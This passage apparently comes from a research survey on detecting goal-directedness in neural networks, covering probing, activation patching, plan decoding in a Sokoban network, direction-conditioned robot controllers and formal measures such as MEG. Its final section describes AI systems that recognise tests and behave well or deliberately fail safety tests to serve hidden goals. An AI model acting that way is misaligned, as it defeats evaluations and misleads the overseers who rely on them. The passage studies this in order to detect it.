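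To test whether the map drives the moves, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing a single layer's activity at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the symbols describing the grid or just before the answer. This is weak evidence that the map drives the moves, because replacing everything the model computes about the grid is close to showing it a different grid. The probes therefore show that the model contains information about the goal, but not that it uses this information in the form the probes read.

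An earlier experiment on a smaller network had a clearer result. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They decoded plans for moving the boxes from the network's internal activity, and when they altered those plans, the network's behaviour changed to match. Evidence of this kind distinguishes a planner from a lookup table with the same outputs, because a lookup table contains no plan to alter.

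Researchers can also build the signal in and test whether the network depends on it. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots whose controllers receive the direction and distance to the goal. The direction is on a map of the environment that the critic learns, in which places are far apart if it is hard to get from one to the other.

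In October 2026 they reported experiments that changed only this direction and kept the trained controller the same. In a U-shaped maze, the robot reached its goal in 45.8% of runs with the correct direction and in 0.2% with the direction reversed. Setting the direction to zero or pointing it to a different goal also reduced success substantially. When the robot had to push a puck to a target, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still touched the puck often, so the reversal had impaired its aim more than its ability to move.

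A fall in success shows that the controller depends on the signal, but scrambling almost any important input would also lower success. A test in a simpler maze gives better evidence that the signal steers the robot in a sensible direction. The researchers replaced the final goal with either a point halfway along the shortest route or a point equally far away but off the route. The controller's first move was correct in 95.2% of cases with the point on the route, against 41.9% with the other point.

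However, the designers supplied this signal and knew what it meant. The experiment doesn't show that anyone can find such a signal in a network that developed its own, as most trained systems do. It also doesn't show what the robot would pursue if nobody gave it a target.

### Bringing the formal measures inside the network

None of these studies of internal activity used MEG or a free-energy measure to test whether what they found amounted to pursuing a goal. One way to do so would be to apply MEG to a network's hidden states, as MacDermott and colleagues propose.

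The activity in a network's last layers largely determines its action, so a flexible utility function over that activity could reward whatever the network was about to do. Every deterministic policy would then get the maximum score, as it does when the target includes the actions themselves. To avoid this, the measure would have to use activity that represents the surroundings, such as the decoded position of the goal, and researchers would first have to show what that activity represents.

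The natural way to test the free-energy view is to decode a network's beliefs and check whether they change as Bayes' rule requires when new evidence arrives. The grid study couldn't test this because the model saw the whole grid from the start. Arghal and colleagues chose this design because language models wandered back and forth so much in partly hidden grids that it was hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of purpose.

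Either measure would still need an intervention as well, to show that the beliefs or preferences it found actually drove the network's moves.

### Systems that can recognise a test

All the behavioural methods assume that a system acts the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if doing so served those goals.

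Suppose a mouse avoids the cheese whenever it smells the experimenter and eats it otherwise. If the experimenter is present at every test, the mouse seems to avoid cheese reliably. Moving the cheese doesn't reveal the mouse's full policy, because the mouse avoids the cheese in the new place too, so it passes the causal test as an agent with the goal of avoiding cheese. Its signed MEG is −0.69 in every world the experimenter tries.

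The mouse can do this without an elaborate plan, simply by reacting to something that is always present in tests and absent elsewhere. Training could produce such a reaction by accident. Bellot and colleagues' bounds cover this case as well. If the experimenter's smell accompanies every observation, the observer has seen none of the situations without it, so the bounds rule out nothing.

An experimenter who suspects the smell can mask it and see whether the mouse's behaviour changes. With an AI system, the clue could be anything from an unrealistic name in a document to the absence of real users, and removing one clue may leave others. If researchers could find the network's internal signal for being in a test, they could change it directly and see what the network does. But a signal that researchers can read may not be one that the network uses, which is the problem Arghal and colleagues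 met with the map.
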